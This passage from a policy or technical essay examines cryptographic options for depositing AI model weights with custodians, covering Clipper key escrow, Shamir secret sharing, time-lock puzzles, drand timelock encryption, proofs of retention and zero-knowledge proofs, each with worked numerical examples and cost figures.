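The White House (1994) later chose NIST and a division of the Treasury Department as the key holders. Both belonged to the executive branch, like the FBI and the other federal agencies that would ask for keys. Splitting the keys protected people from one dishonest office, but it didn't reassure anyone who distrusted the whole government. The government had classified the encryption method, so the public couldn't examine it, although the White House offered to show it to a panel of outside experts.

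Buyers could also choose foreign products or free encryption software, and hardly anyone except the Justice Department bought the chip. The digital rights group EFF recalls "massive public opposition" and says the proposal was dead by 1996. By then, researchers had shown that its safeguard was technically unsound.

A compulsory deposit rule wouldn't depend on customers in this way, but developers and foreign governments could raise the same objection to custodians who all answer to one president. Clipper's key holders could be fairly sure of receiving the real keys because a government contractor programmed the chips. Under an AI deposit rule, the developer would supply the material, so custodians would be less sure that it was genuine.

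### Splitting a key among five holders

Secret sharing is a more flexible way to divide a key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each person a single number.

For an AI deposit, the custodian would encrypt the weights with a short key, store the encrypted file and split only the key. Suppose the key is 42 (a real one would have nearly 80 digits) and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key picks two random numbers, say 15 and 7, and calculates 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*² for each holder, where *x* is the holder's number from 1 to 5. Each holder's share is the remainder after dividing the result by the prime number 97.

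| Holder (*x*) | 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*² | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover 42. Holders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results, which gives 192 − 9 + 53 = 236. Dividing 236 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use the multipliers 6, −8 and 3 and get −346, and adding 97 four times gives 42 again.

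Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 can work out that the key equals 86 plus holder 3's share, minus 97 if the total is above 96. But that share could be any number from 0 to 96, so the key could also be any number in that range. No amount of computing power would help them narrow it down.

Splitting the key into shares makes theft much harder. Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief during the life of the deposit. If the thefts are independent, the chance of a thief getting at least three shares is about 0.12%. The chance of a thief getting the key would be 5% with a single custodian and 23% with five custodians who each held a full copy. Real thefts might not be independent, since the same attack could work on all holders that use the same software. The holders can also periodically replace their shares with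 points on a new curve that hides the same key. Old and new shares can't be combined, so a thief has to steal three from the same set.

Refusal and collusion are harder to deal with because protecting against one makes the other easier.

| Shares needed | Holders who could open the deposit secretly | Holders who could block its release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
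| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of three, any three holders can rebuild the key, whether they are obeying a court or conspiring, and the mathematics leaves no record if they combine their shares in private. The choice of holders therefore matters as much as the threshold. A statute could give shares to a regulator, a court, an escrow firm, a consumer group and the developer, which have little reason to conspire. The developer couldn't block a release alone, since the other holders would have enough shares without it. But once three holders combine their shares, the computer they use has the whole key, and whoever controls that computer can copy it.

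### Locks made of computation

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed a lock that needs no key holders and opens only after a computer has worked on it continuously for a set time. One use they suggested was key escrow in which the government could read people's keys only after a fixed period, such as a year.

The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a public number *n*. To solve the puzzle, someone starts with a number *a*, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*, then does the same to each result, for a total of *t* squarings. The final result, *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, reveals the key to the encrypted file.

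With the primes 11 and 23, *n* is 253. Starting from 2, squaring ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253 gives 4, 16, 3 (from 256), 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so ten computers can't share out the ten steps. Rivest and colleagues compare this to having a baby, which two women can't do in four and a half months. A faster computer would help, but a thousand computers of the same speed would take as long as one.

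The creator can take a shortcut because only the creator knows the primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 2^10, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 leaves a remainder of 144, and 2^144 and 2^1,024 both leave a remainder of 71 when divided by 253. In a real puzzle, this replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who could work out the primes from *n* could use the same shortcut, so the primes must be very large and the creator must delete them afterwards. No other practical shortcut is known.

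In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 to celebrate 35 years of computer science research at MIT. The solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted the puzzle to take another 35 years to solve. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explains how he chose the number of squarings required, about 80 trillion. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 a second in 1999 and expected that speed to rise about 65-fold by the end of the 35 years.

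MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop chip. Another team needed two months, using a programmable chip and a new method of squaring. The speeds below follow from these figures.

| Computer | Squarings a second | Time for 80 trillion |
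|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2034 | 195,000 | 13 years |
| Fabrot's desktop chip | 720,000 | 3.5 years |
| The programmable chip | 15 million | 2 months |

The puzzle was solved early because single computers became faster than Rivest had expected, not because anyone broke its mathematics. A specialised programmable chip was about 21 times faster than Fabrot's, so a lock designed to keep a deposit closed for a year against his chip would have lasted about 17 days against the programmable one. Governments and frontier developers can afford the best hardware, so they would probably read the deposit before anyone else.

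A time-lock puzzle could also open too late. It gets closer to being solved only while somebody is computing, so a ten-year puzzle that nobody starts for five years opens about fifteen years after it was set. It is also unclear how long Rivest's replacement puzzle should take to solve. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives at least 15 years, while the transcript of Rivest's talk gives a target of 50.

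The worst problem with using time-lock puzzles for AI is that nobody can cancel one after it is published. Suppose a custodian publishes a model's encrypted weights with a puzzle designed to take a year to solve, and after six months researchers discover that the model can help people make biological weapons. Anyone who has downloaded the file can keep working on the puzzle, whatever a court or regulator orders. A legal trigger based on training compute may also be hard to predict, but a custodian can refuse to act on it. The custodian could keep the encrypted file private until the planned release date, but then everyone would have to trust the custodian again.

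### Timed release by a network

A network of key holders can time a release much more accurately. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, runs such a network using software called drand. Each member holds a share of a secret key, and at regular intervals the members jointly sign the number of the current round. Nobody can produce the signature early unless enough members cooperate.

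drand (2023) describes how this signature doubles as a decryption key. To lock a file, the owner works out which round will fall on the chosen date. If rounds are three seconds apart, a date one year away is 10,512,000 rounds ahead. The owner encrypts the file with an ordinary short key, then locks that key using the round number and the network's public key. When the round arrives, the network publishes its signature and anyone who has the file can open it. The members don't need to store the file or even know that it exists.

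The size of the file hardly matters, because only the short key is time-locked. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler point out in *tlock* that the owner can also encrypt the file for a particular recipient before locking it. A developer could therefore lock a deposit so that only a regulator could read it, and only after the release date. The paper reported that the network had not gone down since its launch.

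The League's members could still conspire. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the current network started with 18 organisations running 22 nodes (the computers that hold the shares). Some organisations ran more than one node, so if 12 nodes were enough to sign, as few as eight organisations could have controlled them. Those organisations could have calculated every future key and opened every locked file without anyone noticing.

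The network might also shut down before a deposit is due to open. Members can pass their role to new ones without changing the public key, so existing files stay usable, and drand's *Security Model* recommends doing this often. But if the League closed, its members would delete their keys, and any deposit due to open later would stay sealed. The League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, part of a grant record, lists maintenance work only up to the last quarter of 2026. A quantum computer could instead open every file early. Drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023) told users to expect at least five years of security. That covers a one-year delay, but not a deposit that must stay secret for decades.

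Like a time-lock puzzle, this kind of lock is very hard to cancel. The same signature opens every file locked to a given moment, so the League couldn't block the release of one dangerous model without withholding the signature from everybody else. The lock also depends only on the date, so it can't be set to open when a developer goes bankrupt or an open-weight model catches up.

A statute could combine the network with Shamir's method. The custodian would encrypt the deposit with a key split among five holders, then put a drand lock around the result. Before the release date, three dishonest holders still couldn't open the file. After it, the holders could refuse to release a model that had turned out to be dangerous, but they could also block a lawful release. Using both locks would protect against early release better than using either alone, but if either failed, the deposit would be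 unreadable.

### Proving that a developer still has a file

A developer could instead keep the only copy and prove that it hasn't changed or deleted it. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, in which the developer publishes the file's fingerprint on the day it finishes training. If it later produces a different file, the fingerprints won't match. Someone could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of hyperparameters, and test each guess against the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

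A fingerprint doesn't show that the file still exists, because a developer could publish the fingerprint and delete the file the next day. The proof-of-retention proposal, described at the start as a way to preserve retired models, therefore requires the developer to post a new proof at regular intervals. A common approach is to divide the file into millions of blocks and test a random selection. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, testing 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing the loss. The selection must be unpredictable, or the developer could keep only the blocks it expected to need.

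These proofs reveal nothing about the weights. According to the proposal, they also carry less risk of theft than escrow because nobody makes another copy. But they offer much less than escrow if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate, because an earlier proof can't force the developer to hand over the weights and customers can't run a model from its fingerprint. Proofs of retention are therefore better suited to a rule that requires developers to keep old models for inspectors than to one that requires release.

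The proposal suggests that developers could publish a first proof when they launch a model and let an auditor confirm later that the file was genuine. If a developer's records were poor, the auditor could compare the stored model's answers with those in old conversations.

### Proofs about hidden models

Zero-knowledge proofs can do some of this checking without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides them into proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that a developer carried out each step of training correctly, and proofs that the training had some narrower property.

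*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that covers training. The developer publishes commitments to its data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask about the hidden data or model, such as whether the training images include anything similar to a copyrighted picture. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it calculated the answer honestly.

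Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. A copyright check on about 1,000 pictures of flowers cost $108. An audit that involved training the recommender twice cost $8,456. Proving a single training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision, though anyone could check the proof in about a hundredth of a second. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which a frontier developer might consider secret. It also can't detect deliberately poisoned data.

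Nobody appears to have extended this to the full training of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls doing so "prohibitively expensive" and cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that speed, proving 500,000 steps one after another would take about 14 years, and each step in a frontier run involves far more computation.

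Liang and colleagues propose proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then proves the model's score. The proof shows that the committed model has certain abilities, but not how the developer made it.

Proofs that a particular model produced an answer have improved rapidly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) could demonstrate them only on small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that one older system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports far better results and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model.

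| System | What it proves | Largest model (billions of weights) | Speed or cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | A score on the auditor's questions | 13 | 131 seconds for the main operations | Yes, by design |
| Sable | A whole answer | 32 | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a passage | 401 | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

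These proofs could greatly improve the correspondence checks described for Huawei and TikTok. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge a provider to prove that an earlier answer came from the advertised model. A custodian could do the same and compare the fingerprint in each proof with that of the deposited weights. If a developer secretly used a different model for 5% of its answers, a custodian who picked 59 past answers at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the developer couldn't prove. At Sable's price, 59 proofs would cost less than $4, though proofs for a frontier model would cost more.

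There are two practical obstacles. First, chips normally round slightly unpredictably when they run models, so Sable and FlashProve replace the original model with a whole-number version. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to the public, or an honest developer's answers would often fail the check. Second, Sable leaks a little information with each proof and would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so a custodian would need a system like FlashProve.

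### Finding the right file

Cryptographic tools let a custodian show that a file is intact, that someone still holds it, or that it opened on time. An auditor must still establish that it is the right file. Rivest and colleagues warned in 1996 that people could share a key perfectly and then find that it unlocked junk.

The auditor's most important work would therefore come before anyone locks the deposit. It would fingerprint the weights on the live servers and watch the developer encrypt those same weights. It would then have three holders combine their shares and decrypt a sample, because a mistake at this stage might otherwise go unnoticed until the release date. Proofs of answers could replace some of the later checks on public models. They wouldn't help with a model the developer never declared, since the custodian would have neither its fingerprint nor any of its answers.

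Algorithmic secrets would need the most human judgement to verify. A developer could remove the most valuable page from its training recipe, publish a hash of the rest, split the decryption key among five honest holders and release the file on time. Every cryptographic check would still pass. An auditor could discover the omission only by questioning the engineers who wrote the recipe.
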